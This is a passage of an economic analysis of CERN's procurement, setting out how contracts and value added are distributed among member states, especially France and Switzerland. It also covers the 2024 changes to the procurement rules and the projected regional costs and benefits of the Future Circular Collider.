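| China | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Dividing contracts by contributions gives return coefficients of 2.0 for France and 7.0 for Switzerland. These are close to the rough coefficients of 2.5 and 6.2 for supplies, services and utilities in 2023, even though the methods and periods differ. The coefficients fall to 1.5 and 4.6 when all effects are counted.

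Switzerland's share falls by about a third when orders are traced through supply chains, and France's by about a fifth. Switzerland's share likely falls further because firms in a small economy have to buy more of their inputs abroad. Another likely reason is that France sells CERN a lot of electricity and construction work, which need fewer imported inputs than electronics do. Germany's share rises because its firms make components and machinery for contractors in other countries.

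Countries that are not CERN members, associates or observers pay nothing to CERN and won about 2% of its contracts, but they received 13% of the effects of its orders. China's share of the effects rose from 0.5% to 5% over the period, although CERN bought almost nothing directly from Chinese firms.

Multiplying the shares by the study's totals, including CHF 1,089 million in contributions, turns them into yearly sums in millions of francs:

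| Country | Pays | Wins in contracts | Direct and indirect value added | All effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 160 | 166 | 126 | 153 |
| Switzerland | 39 | 145 | 100 | 112 |
| Germany | 223 | 40 | 49 | 63 |
| United Kingdom | 168 | 36 | 36 | 42 |
| Italy | 121 | 38 | 36 | 44 |

France wins slightly more in contracts than it contributes, but it keeps only CHF 126 million of value added from CERN's purchases, about a fifth less than its contribution. Even with induced effects included, the total falls slightly short of what it contributes. Switzerland's value added is two and a half times its contribution. Germany earns more from CERN's purchases than its own contracts are worth, but less than a quarter of what it contributes.

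These comparisons overstate every country's return relative to its regular contribution, because the contracts include purchases that the experiments financed from other sources. But the study leaves out what CERN's staff spend locally from their salaries, so both hosts earn more from CERN than the table shows.

The study's breakdown by product gives contract shares of 31.3% for France and 26.6% for Switzerland, compared with 28.9% and 25.3% in its country table. Streicher and Gabelberger don't explain the difference, but they may have used two different totals. Rosemberg and colleagues, who worked with the same data, put CERN's average purchases at CHF 543 million a year, 30 million less than WIFO's country table. For Switzerland, 26.6% of the smaller total is CHF 144 million, and 25.3% of the larger one is CHF 145 million. For France, the equivalent amounts are CHF 170 million and CHF 166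 million. The different totals would therefore explain most of the gap if the extra 30 million went mainly to other countries. Either way, the gap is too small to change the hosts' position.

### Contracts follow contributions only outside the host states

In Streicher and Gabelberger's figures, Switzerland contributes less than a fifth as much as Germany but wins more than three times as much in contracts. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that contracts "roughly follow" contributions.

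The claim holds in a limited sense for the other members, since those that contribute more tend to win more in contracts. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Across the 23 members in WIFO's country table, the correlation between contributions and contracts is only about 0.5, but it rises to about 0.9 when the two host countries, France and Switzerland, are excluded.

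The 21 non-host members together paid about 80% of contributions but won 38% of contracts, an average coefficient of 0.47. Among those that paid at least 1% of contributions, Belgium came closest to balance, at 0.85, and Norway was last, at 0.17. Germany was at 0.34 and the United Kingdom at 0.40. Italy is comfortably above 1.0 for supplies in CERN's official figures but reached only 0.60 here, partly because WIFO also counts the electricity and services that the hosts mostly provide.

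The host countries take just over half of the contracts, and the other members divide most of the rest roughly in proportion to what they pay.

### How much of the hosts' lead is local purchasing?

Streicher and Gabelberger attribute the hosts' share to geography, because CERN needs many goods and services that are best bought nearby, such as electricity, construction, repairs and security. Their breakdown of contracts by product fits this explanation much better for France than for Switzerland.

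The table groups the product classes into four named classes, manufactured goods, and everything else. The percentages are shares of all CERN contracts. The coefficients compare each host's share of a group with its share of contributions.

| Type of purchase | All countries | France | Switzerland | French coefficient | Swiss coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, construction, repair and security | 32.6% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
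| Manufactured goods | 45.4% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Transport, software, engineering and other | 22.2% | 4.9% | 10.0% | 1.5 | 12.5 |

The four local categories account for more than half of France's contracts. Electricity alone makes up a quarter, or about CHF 44 million a year. France's coefficient for everything else is 1.5, above average but far below Switzerland's.

For Switzerland, the same local services account for only a quarter of contracts. They are worth about CHF 38 million a year, which alone nearly matches the Swiss contribution of CHF 39 million. Local services do not explain the other three quarters, worth more than CHF 110 million a year. Switzerland's coefficient is even slightly higher for manufactured goods, which a firm can ship from anywhere in Europe, than for the services that are supposed to favour it.

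Construction is also less local than the study suggests. France and Switzerland won all of the electricity contracts and about four fifths of the repair work, but only 54% of construction. For buildings, their combined share was about a third, and Spanish firms won more than either host country. As in CERN's figures for 2014, distant firms evidently found large building contracts worth competing for, even if some of the work then went to local subcontractors.

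Computers, electronics and optical equipment are the largest identifiable group of products that Swiss firms sell to CERN. Swiss firms won 38% of these contracts, worth about CHF 32 million a year, compared with 15% for French firms and 9% for German ones. Switzerland makes scientific instruments and electronics, but many computers and components probably reached CERN through Swiss distributors or the Swiss branches of foreign manufacturers.

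CERN's official data, which classify purchases by country of origin, provide some support for this. Switzerland's coefficient for purchases by the information technology department was 2.77 in 2017, which is about 11% of those purchases at the current scale of contributions. The periods and product groups differ from WIFO's, but the gap between 38% and 11% is roughly what one would expect if many Swiss sellers were reselling imported equipment.

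Resale would also make the model overstate Swiss value added. If a Swiss dealer sells an imported server, the model counts the order as Swiss electronics production, including a manufacturer's wages and profits, although the dealer keeps only its margin. In the extreme case, all the Swiss electronics would be imports sold at a margin of 15%. At the Swiss average of 69 francs of value added per 100 francs of contracts, the model would attribute about CHF 22 million a year to these orders, instead of about 5 million. Correcting this would reduce total Swiss value added from CHF 100 million a year to about 83 million, still more than twice the country's contribution.

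Resale by distributors can explain part of Switzerland's lead in contracts, but not most of it. The official coefficient for supplies, which excludes resale, was still between 4 and 5, or slightly above 5, in recent years.

The residual "other" category is larger still, with Swiss contracts of about CHF 41 million a year. It includes chemicals, professional services, publishing (which covers software) and many smaller items. Some of this spending may be local. Rosemberg and colleagues note that CERN spends heavily on temporary staff and administrative services at its site, which WIFO's four local categories do not obviously include. Even if everything under "other" and all transport were local, Swiss firms would still have won 11.5% of CERN's contracts, or about CHF 66 million a year, through goods, software and engineering.

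CERN may also buy locally even when it doesn't have to, because that is easier. An engineer who needs a pump quickly will call a nearby supplier, whoever made the pump. Small orders add up to enough for this to matter. According to Rosemberg and colleagues, CERN spent CHF 3.2 billion on orders below CHF 50,000 between 1999 and 2024, or about CHF 125 million a year. If Swiss firms won half of that, small orders would account for more than 40% of their contracts. Neither study breaks small orders down by country, so this remains a guess, though CERN could easily check it.

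CERN's guidance suggests that it regards some of this buying as avoidable. *Procurement up to 200kCHF IdeaSquare*, CERN's instructions for an innovation workspace at the laboratory, requires staff to contact at least three firms for such orders, if possible in poorly balanced member states and not in host countries. That advice would have little point if only a local firm could do the work.

WIFO's explanation is largely right for France, and a French government could fairly argue that much of its return is due to location. The Swiss return looks more like a mixture of local services, resale, convenience and competitive industry, though the published data don't show the proportions. Other members have a better case for competing for the Swiss share than for the French one, because more of it consists of things their own firms could supply.

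### What a CERN contract does for a firm

Value added measures what an order pays for, but a contract may also change the firm that wins it. Rosemberg and colleagues, from the consultancies Technopolis and CSIL, studied 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024. Each firm had at least one order above CHF 10,000 and accounts in Orbis, a commercial database of companies.

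The researchers matched these suppliers with firms that had never sold to CERN but were in the same country and narrowly defined industry, had the same legal form and were of similar size in the year before the first order. Within five years of that order, the suppliers' turnover had risen by 14% more on average than that of the comparison firms, their employment by 13% more, and their tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, by 27% more.

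Intangible assets, which include software and patents, grew by 63% more, and the gain appeared within a year. The number of patents that the firms held grew by 15% more, but only after about four years. In *Overcoming the innovation threshold through innovative public procurement*, Bastianin, Castelnovo and Zirulia (2025) compared CERN suppliers with matched firms and found that a contract made a firm more likely to apply for its first patent, with the effect emerging after three to seven years. The similar delays in the two studies make it more plausible that firms learn from working for CERN, since orders alone would raise sales much sooner than patents.

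Rosemberg and colleagues present their estimates as the causal effect of supplying CERN. That interpretation requires the comparison firms to resemble the suppliers in every way that matters for growth, but the matching covers only a few characteristics. A firm that has just hired a good engineer or decided to expand abroad may be more likely both to bid for a CERN contract and to grow, and its size in the year before its first order would not show this. Firms that bid for the same contracts and narrowly lost would make a better comparison, because they too wanted the work and thought they could do it.

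The 14% also includes the CERN orders. One large order could account for much of the increase at a small workshop, while a bigger company's growth would have to come from other customers. Some of the growth may also come at the expense of competitors. If a supplier near Geneva hires welders from the firm next door, its employment rises without any gain for the region.

It is even less certain that the averages apply to the host countries. CERN gained about 1,000 new suppliers a year over the long period, so the 815 firms are probably less than a tenth of the new suppliers from 2016 to 2024. Most private companies in Switzerland don't have to publish accounts, so the sample may contain few of the Swiss firms that matter most here. By design, it also excludes contractors that have worked at CERN for decades. These firms hold much of the local business, and another contract may change them less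 than a first contract changes a newcomer. The study found that repeated contracts had diminishing returns for innovation.

CERN (2025) surveyed 1,569 firms to which it had paid more than CHF 50,000 in 2022 and 2023, and 502 replied, including 124 Swiss and 79 French firms. Of the respondents, 71% reported a positive effect on sales and 52% had found new markets, but only 25% had hired staff because of CERN. The matched comparison is better evidence of growth, because about two thirds of the firms did not answer the survey and those that did were giving a customer their opinion of it.

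The survey is more useful as a guide to what suppliers value. About 68% considered their work with CERN important to their business, and 63% used it as a reference in their marketing. Such a reference keeps its value as long as CERN is respected and its standards are high, regardless of which country has the most influence over the laboratory. It can also make a firm less dependent on CERN. B&S International, a French company, has provided electrical and mechanical services at CERN since 1978. Rosemberg and colleagues report in one of their case studies that this experience helped it win work from France's atomic energy commission, a neutron research facility in Sweden and ITER.

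## CERN's rules for steering contracts away from well-supplied members

CERN has rules that shift contracts from well balanced members to poorly balanced ones, and France and Switzerland have the most to lose from them. In June 2024 the Council voted unanimously to strengthen these rules, which suggests that no host constituency controls CERN, since one that did should have been able to stop them. However, the rules have affected few contracts so far, and they barely apply to services and utilities, which account for nearly two thirds of what the hosts' firms sell to CERN.

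### The alignment rule

The alignment rule gives firms offering goods from poorly balanced members a second chance to win a contract. It applies to contracts above CHF 100,000 that CERN awards to the lowest bid meeting its requirements. Under CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025), a bid qualifies if at least 60% of its value originates in poorly balanced members.

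Suppose CERN wants to buy vacuum pumps and receives four acceptable bids:

| Origin of the pumps | Status | Bid (CHF) | Above the lowest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Well balanced | 500,000 | – |
| Germany | Poorly balanced | 560,000 | 12% |
| United Kingdom | Poorly balanced | 590,000 | 18% |
| Poland | Poorly balanced | 620,000 | 24% |

The Swiss bid of CHF 500,000 is the lowest, so CERN considers bids from poorly balanced states that are within 20% of it, or up to CHF 600,000. It first asks the German firm to match the Swiss price. If the German firm agrees, it gets the contract at that price. If it refuses, CERN makes the same offer to the British firm, and if that firm also refuses, the Swiss firm wins. The Polish bid is too high to qualify. If the German bid had been the lowest, the German firm would have won outright, and the Swiss firm would have had no right to match it.

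CERN can also split the contract, which is worse for the Swiss firm. It asks the poorly balanced bidders within the 20% margin to come as close as they can to the lowest price, and divides the work among those whose new prices it accepts. The Swiss firm gets nothing unless too few of them lower their prices enough. If the German firm took 60% of the order at a rate of CHF 515,000 for the whole order, and the British firm took 40% at a rate of CHF 520,000, CERN would pay CHF 517,000, or 3.4% more than the Swiss bid.

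CERN also reduces the advantage of being nearby by normally ranking bids for supplies on their price before delivery. It uses delivered prices only when transport would make the lowest bid over 10% more expensive than the cheapest delivered bid. A Finnish manufacturer can therefore beat a Geneva workshop even if its freight costs are somewhat higher.

CERN rarely applies the alignment rule. Unnervik (2023), in *Proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules*, counted 25 cases from 2018 to 2022, about 2.5% of all tenders, with only two in 2022. The rule applies only when a well balanced bidder ranks first and a poorly balanced bidder close behind is willing to cut its price by up to a sixth.

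### Limited tendering before and after 2024

In a limited tender, CERN contacts only firms that offer goods from members with low returns. Under the rules CERN adopted in 2017, these were members with a supplies coefficient below 0.4. The table shows how often CERN used limited tenders. CERN uses price enquiries, a simpler procedure, for smaller purchases and invitations to tender for larger ones. The figures up to 2022 come from *Discussion of proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules* (Lara, 2023), and those for 2023 come from Lara's March 2024 proposal to the Finance Committee.

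| Year | Limited price enquiries | Limited invitations to tender |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 of 180 | 0 of 80 |
| 2019 | 4 of 107 | 0 of 82 |
| 2020 | 0 of 114 | 0 of 62 |
| 2021 | 4 of 90 | 1 of 76 |
| 2022 | 14 of 150 | 3 of 78 |
| 2023 | 8 of 133 | 3 of 126 |

Over the six years, CERN ran 38 limited tenders out of 1,278, or 3%.

The fixed threshold was part of the problem. As more members rose above 0.4, fewer firms could compete in a limited tender, and prices were likely to be higher. Lara also described a "yo-yo effect", in which CERN could no longer include a country's firms once the country passed 0.4, and the country's return could then drop again.

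CERN's procurement staff first considered raising the threshold to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The rule the Council adopted in June 2024 instead makes the 12 members with the lowest coefficients eligible, whatever their level, and requires at least 60% of the goods to originate in one or more of them. This made the United Kingdom eligible. It is the second-largest contributor, and its coefficient of 0.50 would have excluded it before. German, French and Swiss firms remain ineligible, although Germany is poorly balanced.

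CERN's guidelines suggest a limited tender only where CERN can identify at least four potential bidders for a price enquiry, or six for an invitation to tender. According to the guidelines, CERN does not expect limited tenders to exceed 25% of its procedures, or 15% of their value.

CERN is aiming for much less than that. In its procurement strategy for 2025–2030, it set a target of at least 20 limited tenders a year, only three more than Lara counted in 2022 under the old rule. In 2025, CERN carried out a total of 297 price enquiries above CHF 50,000 and invitations to tender, so 20 would be about 7% of them. Its 2025 annual report does not give the number of limited tenders, so it is unclear whether CERN reached the target.

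### What fair return costs

The main objection to fair return is that it makes a laboratory pay more for what it buys, which leaves less money for research. CERN staff accept part of this objection. Unnervik named weak competition and potentially high prices as risks of limited tendering.

Under the alignment rule, CERN does not pay more than the lowest bid, because the winner has to match it. But the rule could raise the lowest bid itself. A Swiss firm has less reason to spend weeks preparing a bid if it can offer the lowest price and lose, and a German firm may hold back its best price if it might get a second chance. With about five cases a year, though, few bidders can expect the rule to decide their tender, so the effect is probably small.

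Limited tendering can raise prices directly. As a safeguard, if CERN can divide a purchase into at least two contracts, it runs an open tender alongside the limited one. It does not award the more expensive contract if the price difference is above:

- 20% for contracts up to CHF 500,000
- 15% for contracts between CHF 500,000 and CHF 1 million
- 10% for larger contracts

Lara's draft of October 2023 would have allowed a price difference of up to 30%. On a purchase that costs CHF 2 million in the open tender, the maximum premium fell from CHF 600,000 under that draft to CHF 200,000.

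These limits keep the likely cost low. Suppose limited tenders accounted for 15% of supplies, or about CHF 44 million at 2025 spending, and each cost 10–20% more than an open tender. CERN would pay an extra CHF 4–9 million a year, less than 1% of its budget. However, the safeguard works only when CERN runs both a limited and an open tender. If it can't divide a purchase, it has no open-tender price for comparison, so the extra cost of the restriction is unknown.

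The best reply to the cost objection is that CERN's ordinary purchasing is not fully competitive either. The members' industrial liaison officers complained in a 2018 ILO Forum draft, *Best practices ideas for improvement of industrial return*, that many technical staff kept their own lists of suppliers or used firms they already knew, which were often local. If this habit keeps a cheaper Portuguese firm from hearing about an order, a rule that makes CERN search more widely could save money.

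The liaison officers also argued that limited tenders let newcomers learn CERN's procedures while facing less competition. If so, CERN would pay a little more at first but have more good suppliers later. The yo-yo effect is weak evidence against this. If limited tenders had made a country's firms competitive, its return should have held up after they lost their protection, but small countries' coefficients fluctuate a lot anyway.

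A government may also find it easier to justify its contribution if its own firms receive some of the work, and a premium of less than 1% would be a good price for a large member's continued support. But this assumes that contracts affect a government's willingness to pay, which is hard to test.

### How the 2024 amendments passed

CERN began work on the amendments in 2022, and its procurement staff discussed them with the liaison officers in five rounds. The Finance Committee considered the proposal in March 2024. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024), the official summary of the June meeting, records that the Council approved the amendments on the committee's recommendation, with immediate effect. Hartley's *Streamlined procurement now helps us all* reports that the vote was unanimous.

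The official summary gives no national positions. CERN's *Group meeting (March 2024)* (2024), a set of internal slides by the procurement staff, includes a short note on the Finance Committee's reaction that lists Austria, France, Italy and Belgium as having appreciated the work. The note also covers how limited tendering would operate, whether to use EU procurement rules, and keeping CERN's costs as low as possible, but it does not attribute these points to any country. The tighter price limits in the final guidelines would fit the concern about cost, which any large contributor could have raised.

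France's support is notable because limited tendering excludes French products. The note doesn't mention Switzerland, but it also omits Germany, the United Kingdom and most other members, so the omission is weak evidence of Switzerland's position. According to SERI (2025), the Swiss state secretariat for research, the canton of Geneva supports Switzerland's delegation to the Council and its committees. Swiss suppliers therefore had a possible route to their delegation through the canton. There is no public record of a Swiss objection to the amendments.

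The unanimous vote is limited evidence of the hosts' goodwill, because they probably could not have blocked the amendments, and a delegation that expects to lose may prefer to vote with the majority. When CERN changed the same rules in 2017, it needed the support of two thirds of all member states in the Council. The Finance Committee's recommendation needed the same majority, and the members supporting it had to pay 51% of contributions. France and Switzerland have two votes between them and pay about a sixth of contributions.

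The amendments also doubled most of the financial thresholds in CERN's procedures, some of which dated from 1965. For example, purchases between CHF 200,000 and CHF 400,000 no longer require a market survey and a full invitation to tender. According to CERN, this allowed 65 purchases in 2025 to go through a procedure that typically takes three months instead of nine.

One of the new thresholds may even help local suppliers. CERN's staff now need three bids only for purchases of at least CHF 10,000, up from CHF 5,000. In 2023 CERN placed 1,558 orders between those amounts, worth CHF 11 million in total. If the liaison officers are right about staff habits, some spending of this kind will go to familiar firms nearby with less competition than before.

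### Results so far

CERN aimed to have no more than three members with a supplies coefficient below 0.4 by the end of 2025. It met this target in 2024 and again in 2025, when only Norway and Israel were below that level. The number of well-balanced members rose from 10 to 11.

Most of this happened before the 2024 amendments. The number of members below 0.4 had already fallen from nine to five in the figures for 2019–22, and Unnervik thought greater use of limited tendering had helped. In 2022, for example, two limited tenders for servers and disk storage led to six contracts. Such purchases can improve a country's coefficient quickly.

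Some countries also left the group without selling more. Ukraine, for example, no longer counts against the target because it has reached its ceiling as an associate member. Brazil and Ireland joined too recently to have a four-year average.

The target is also based on the number of countries rather than the amount of money, so CERN can meet it with a few well-chosen orders even if returns to its largest poorly balanced members don't improve. At 2025 spending, a member that pays 0.5% of contributions needs only about CHF 150,000 more in supplies a year to go from 0.3 to 0.4. Raising the United Kingdom from 0.50 to 1.0 would take about CHF 22 million a year.

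It is too early to judge how the 2024 amendments affected the hosts, because the coefficients for 2022–25 cover only about 18 months under the new rules and payments lag behind orders. The 2017 amendments allow a longer comparison. They came from a working group that CERN's Director-General set up in 2016 to improve the distribution of contracts. Both hosts' supplies coefficients still rose between 2014–17 and 2019–22, though the rules may have slowed the increase.

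### What the rules leave alone

On-site services are mostly exempt in practice. Their target is only 0.4, and CERN states in its guidelines that it does not expect to use limited tendering for them. The alignment rule rarely applies either, because CERN awards most service contracts on "best value for money", which scores bids on quality as well as price and gives no bidder the right to match another's offer.

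The 2024 amendments also made this method easier to use for supplies, because it no longer needed the Finance Committee's advance approval. Unnervik had suggested in 2023 that such purchases should keep some form of alignment, but according to Lara's proposal a year later, this was not possible. The amendments therefore made alignment easier to bypass, even though they expanded another tool for moving contracts away from the hosts. In 2025 CERN used the method for construction contracts for the first time.

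Utilities have no target, and full members have no upper limit on their returns. Associate members have a ceiling, and once a country reaches it, CERN stops placing orders there for the year. Pakistan and Ukraine had reached theirs by March 2024, so Lara expected no new contracts for either in the rest of the year.

The same ceiling, set at a country's contribution, would cut the hosts' sales sharply. Swiss firms sell CERN more than twice what Switzerland contributes, so if CERN spent evenly through the year, Switzerland would reach the ceiling in early June, or sooner once CERN counted the pay of Swiss staff. French firms' sales nearly equal France's contribution, so the pay of French staff would almost certainly take France over the ceiling too.

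### How much the hosts gave up

The sums involved suggest that the hosts gave way only where they had little to lose, rather than accepting real redistribution. If limited tenders reached 15% of supplies and took the same proportion of the hosts' supply sales, French firms would lose about CHF 7 million a year, roughly 4% of their total sales to CERN, and Swiss firms about CHF 8 million, roughly 7%. Alignment would move a few more contracts a year, not all of them away from the hosts.

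Firms in the host countries could also recover part of the loss. CERN's rules for supplies depend on where the goods originate, so a Swiss dealer can qualify for a limited tender by offering British pumps. The dealer would keep its margin, but the manufacturing would move elsewhere.

Under these rules, a Swiss company that bids lowest can still lose a CHF 500,000 order, and it gains nothing from Swiss firms doing well as a group. Such companies have a clear reason to oppose the rules, but they either did not try to stop them or failed. This is evidence that host countries do not control CERN's procurement rules, but it is fairly weak because so little was at stake.

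The drafts of 2023 and 2024 did not propose capping the hosts' returns or reserving some cleaning and maintenance contracts for firms from other countries, either of which would have been a harder test. The hosts' influence could have kept such ideas off the agenda, but practical difficulties are enough to explain the lack of a cap, since CERN could hardly stop buying French electricity mid-year. They are a weaker explanation for not reserving service contracts, because Danish, Spanish and British contractors already do this work at CERN and limited tenders could bring in others.

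## The Geneva region and the proposed Future Circular Collider

A CERN contract with a firm in Zurich or Paris adds to the host states' return but may do little for Geneva or the neighbouring French departments of Ain and Haute-Savoie. These areas have the most at stake in CERN's next big project, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), which would need a new 90.7 km tunnel. CERN expects the FCC to support about 13,000 jobs in France and Switzerland, but the region is still divided over the project. Germany, which would pay the largest share, has objected to the cost.

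### What CERN brings to the region now

CERN's official tables and WIFO's study of past orders give only national figures, so they don't show how much CERN buys in Geneva, Ain or Haute-Savoie. Streicher's *Building CERN's Future Circular Collider* (2023), a WIFO forecast that CERN commissioned, has the same limit. Firms near the laboratory probably do much of its cleaning, maintenance and urgent repair work, but the national figures don't show how much that work is worth.

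Streicher and Gutleber (2025) report in *Building CERN's Future Circular Collider* that about two thirds of CERN's employees, resident visiting scientists and resident contractors live in France and one third in Switzerland. Gutleber works at CERN, which also supplied the data. Since more of these people live in France, the French side probably gets more of their household spending, although they can easily shop across the border.

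For the FCC, Streicher assumed that an average of 3,700 resident staff and scientists would earn about CHF 450 million a year and spend CHF 310 million of it, with CHF 230 million going to France and CHF 80 million to Switzerland. These figures are assumptions about a future project, but they suggest that wages matter at least as much to the region as contracts do.

Visitors also bring in money. Before the pandemic, CERN had about 150,000 visitors a year. Around 55% came in groups whose main purpose was to see the laboratory, and they spent about CHF 800 each during a stay of four or five days, or roughly CHF 66 million a year in total. Some of that was spent as far away as Lausanne and Lyon. CERN has since opened a visitor centre, the Science Gateway, which received 750,000 people in its first two years. The earlier spending figure may not apply to them, because many may live nearby or stay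 only for the day.

The effect of business parks and incubators is harder to measure. A company beside CERN may have moved there for the laboratory's contracts or for Geneva's airport, and its jobs are due to CERN only in the first case. *Retombées socio-économiques du FCC-ee* (2024), a summary of an earlier cost-benefit study, assumes that the FCC would lead to about two new information technology companies a year. That figure covers the whole project, including any companies founded outside the Geneva region.

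Some local benefits do not depend on procurement contracts. Ferney-Voltaire, a French town near the airport, is to receive waste heat from the Large Hadron Collider. The 2024 summary estimated that heat from the FCC could save nearby consumers CHF 455 million.

### What the FCC would cost and where it would stand

The first FCC machine would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, to study the Higgs boson and other known particles more precisely. Around 2070, CERN could use the same tunnel for a more powerful proton collider. CERN and RTE's *Projet du Futur Collisionneur Circulaire* (2026), the dossier for this year's public consultations, puts the cost of the first machine at CHF 15.3 billion. Civil engineering accounts for CHF 6.1 billion of this, accelerators for CHF 5.2 billion and technical infrastructure for CHF 3.0 billion.

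The tunnel would have eight surface sites: five in Haute-Savoie, two in Ain and one in the canton of Geneva. About 92% of the 76 hectares that CERN would reserve for them is in France. CERN has little presence in Haute-Savoie today, so many communes there would first get to know it through the construction work.

More than 1,500 people would work at the eight sites during the busiest years, from 2035 to 2038. If all the excavated rock left by road, the site at Charvonnex and Groisy would add about 100 heavy lorries a day to local traffic. Outside maintenance periods, the running collider would need at most 140 people across the eight sites, with up to 10 at each of the four technical sites and up to 25 at each of the four scientific sites.

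Most of the permanent jobs would therefore be elsewhere, probably around CERN's existing campuses. A commune in Haute-Savoie could lose farmland and have years of lorry traffic, while scientists rented homes in Geneva or the Pays de Gex, the part of Ain next to CERN. The budget includes CHF 188 million for "territorial development", or 1.2% of the total.

### Who would win the construction contracts

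Streicher's January 2023 forecast uses the same input-output method as WIFO's later study of past orders. It assumes construction costs of CHF 12.1 billion, well below the current estimate, so its percentages are more useful than its absolute figures.

The model can't predict who will win orders, so Streicher assumes in his main scenario that each member's share of contracts roughly equals its share of contributions, with some orders going to non-members. An alternative scenario in the appendix is based on past purchasing. Its results match the main scenario's figures multiplied by CERN's official return coefficients for supplies in 2017–20, apart from a small adjustment to the total.

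The table compares both scenarios with the countries' shares of all CERN orders from 1999 to 2024, in per cent.

| Country | Contributions, 2026 | FCC contracts, main scenario | FCC contracts, past supplies | All past CERN orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| France | 13.0 | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Italy | 9.6 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Switzerland | 3.8 | 4 | 18 | 25 |

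At the current cost, the two hosts would win contracts worth about CHF 2.6 billion in the main scenario and CHF 5.0 billion if purchasing followed the pattern of past supplies. If it followed the pattern of all past orders, they would win CHF 8.3 billion. That figure is probably too high, because past orders include a lot of French electricity and on-site services, which would be a smaller part of a construction budget. The Swiss share of those orders also includes imported goods that Swiss dealers resold.

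The main scenario is the least realistic of the three, since contracts at CERN have never followed contributions as closely as it assumes. Streicher acknowledges this but presents the main scenario's results in detail and leaves the alternative to the appendix. The choice makes little difference to France or Germany, but the main results give far too favourable a picture for the United Kingdom. Value added from construction there falls from CHF 1.8 billion in the main scenario to CHF 850 million in the alternative, while in Switzerland it rises from CHF 450 million to CHF 1.75 billion.

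A large contract is also worth less to a tunnelling firm than its full price. Streicher estimates that about three quarters of a tunnel's price pays for materials, machinery and other inputs, leaving about a quarter as the builder's own value added.

### Where the 13,000 jobs come from

The dossier's figure of 13,000 jobs in the host states also comes from Streicher's main scenario. It is an average over 30 years of construction and operation. Dividing his totals for France and Switzerland by 30 gives the following breakdown:

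| Source of the jobs | Average number in France and Switzerland |
|---|---|
| Scientists and staff working on the FCC | 5,700 |
| Spending by resident scientists and staff | 4,900 |
| Spending by visitors | 1,700 |
| Construction, including new renewable power | 900 |
| Purchases for running the collider | 100 |

About 7% of the jobs come from construction. Even if the host countries won the same share of construction contracts as they have of past supply contracts, construction would support only about 400 more jobs on average. The FCC's main economic value to the region would come from the thousands of scientists and engineers it brought or kept there.

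The total of 13,000 jobs overstates what the hosts would gain. Streicher divides all the FCC's scientists and staff equally between France and Switzerland, but he treats 45% of them as non-resident once the collider is running. Many would be on the payroll of universities in other countries. They account for roughly a fifth of the total.

The visitor figure has a similar problem, because Streicher counts the spending of all 300,000 visitors expected each year, including the 150,000 who were already coming. The Science Gateway has since drawn more than 300,000 visitors a year, although no new collider has been built.

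The number of remaining jobs that would be additional depends on what CERN would do after the LHC stops if the FCC were not built. CERN and RTE warn in the summary of their *Projet du Futur Collisionneur Circulaire* that research would then decline quickly and that CERN would eventually serve mainly tourism and education. The 2024 cost-benefit study assumed instead that CERN would carry on with its other accelerators. If the warning is right, the FCC would mostly preserve jobs that the region already has, which gives local people a strong interest in the laboratory's survival. The region has less to lose if CERN would find other work anyway.

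### Gross spending and net benefit

CERN and RTE also give a much larger figure, CHF 49.8 billion in value added worldwide. This is more than twice the CHF 21 billion that Streicher assumed for building and running the FCC, but it measures economic activity, not profit to society. For example, it includes about CHF 4.7 billion in depreciation of the collider itself. Streicher and Gutleber accept that a railway tunnel or a bridge of similar cost would produce much the same total. They think the FCC's advantage over such projects is its longer-term returns, such as new technology and skills.

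The dossier's cost-benefit analysis comes closer to measuring a net gain, because it compares outcomes with and without the FCC. It draws on *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025), a study by researchers at CERN, the consultancy CSIL and other institutions. With future amounts discounted at 2.8% a year, it finds benefits of about CHF 24 billion and costs of CHF 20 billion, a ratio of 1.2.

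| Benefit | Discounted value (CHF billion) |
|---|---|
| Gains to high-technology suppliers | 9.6 |
| Training of young researchers | 5.0 |
| Free software | 4.4 |
| Scientific publications | 2.8 |
| Visitors, on site and online | 2.2 |

The result depends heavily on suppliers' gains. The analysis assumes that CHF 6.9 billion in orders would bring them gains of CHF 17.6 billion before discounting, mostly from later business with other customers. If these gains were about 40% smaller, the FCC's net benefit would disappear. Past CERN suppliers grew faster than similar firms, but that comparison measured turnover, not profit.

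The ratio was much higher in 2024, at 1.66, when the study assumed CHF 12 billion of investment, a lower discount rate and no environmental damage from construction. The newer analysis also leaves out CHF 6.4 billion in less certain benefits and CHF 2.5 billion for reusing the tunnel later. Adding these back would return the ratio to about 1.6, if both figures are discounted like the rest. The result therefore depends as much on the choice of benefits as on the cost of the collider.

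Neither ratio shows whether the FCC is worthwhile for a particular country. The host countries pay about a sixth of the contributions to CERN but would get most of the local spending. They could therefore gain even if the project as a whole made a loss, although the communes beside the building sites could still lose.

### Who would pay extra

According to the dossier, CERN could finance the FCC from its normal budget if members' contributions rose by 1.5% a year for eight years. By the end, annual contributions would be 12.6% higher, or about CHF 156 million based on the 2026 total. Germany would pay CHF 32 million of the increase, France CHF 20 million and Switzerland CHF 6 million.

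If contributions then stayed at the higher level, the increase would raise about CHF 1.8 billion over 15 years, a small part of the CHF 15.3 billion cost. CERN would have to find most of the money by redirecting its existing budget or attracting outside funding. Private donors have pledged €860 million, roughly 5% of the cost, though CERN would have to amend its statutes to accept it. The dossier also mentions associate members, non-members and the EU budget as possible sources, but it lists no special payment by France or Switzerland.

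Germany objected to an earlier version of the plan in 2024, when an official from its research ministry said publicly that the FCC was too expensive, its financing was too uncertain and Germany could not increase its contribution. A government could raise these budget objections however many contracts its firms won.

Low returns would still make it harder for Germany to justify paying more. If members financed the whole project in proportion to their present contributions, Germany would pay CHF 3.1 billion. Its firms would win contracts worth CHF 2.7 billion if their share matched their past share of supplies, but only CHF 1.1 billion if it matched their past share of all orders. Germany would have good reason to complain about its industrial return only in the second case.

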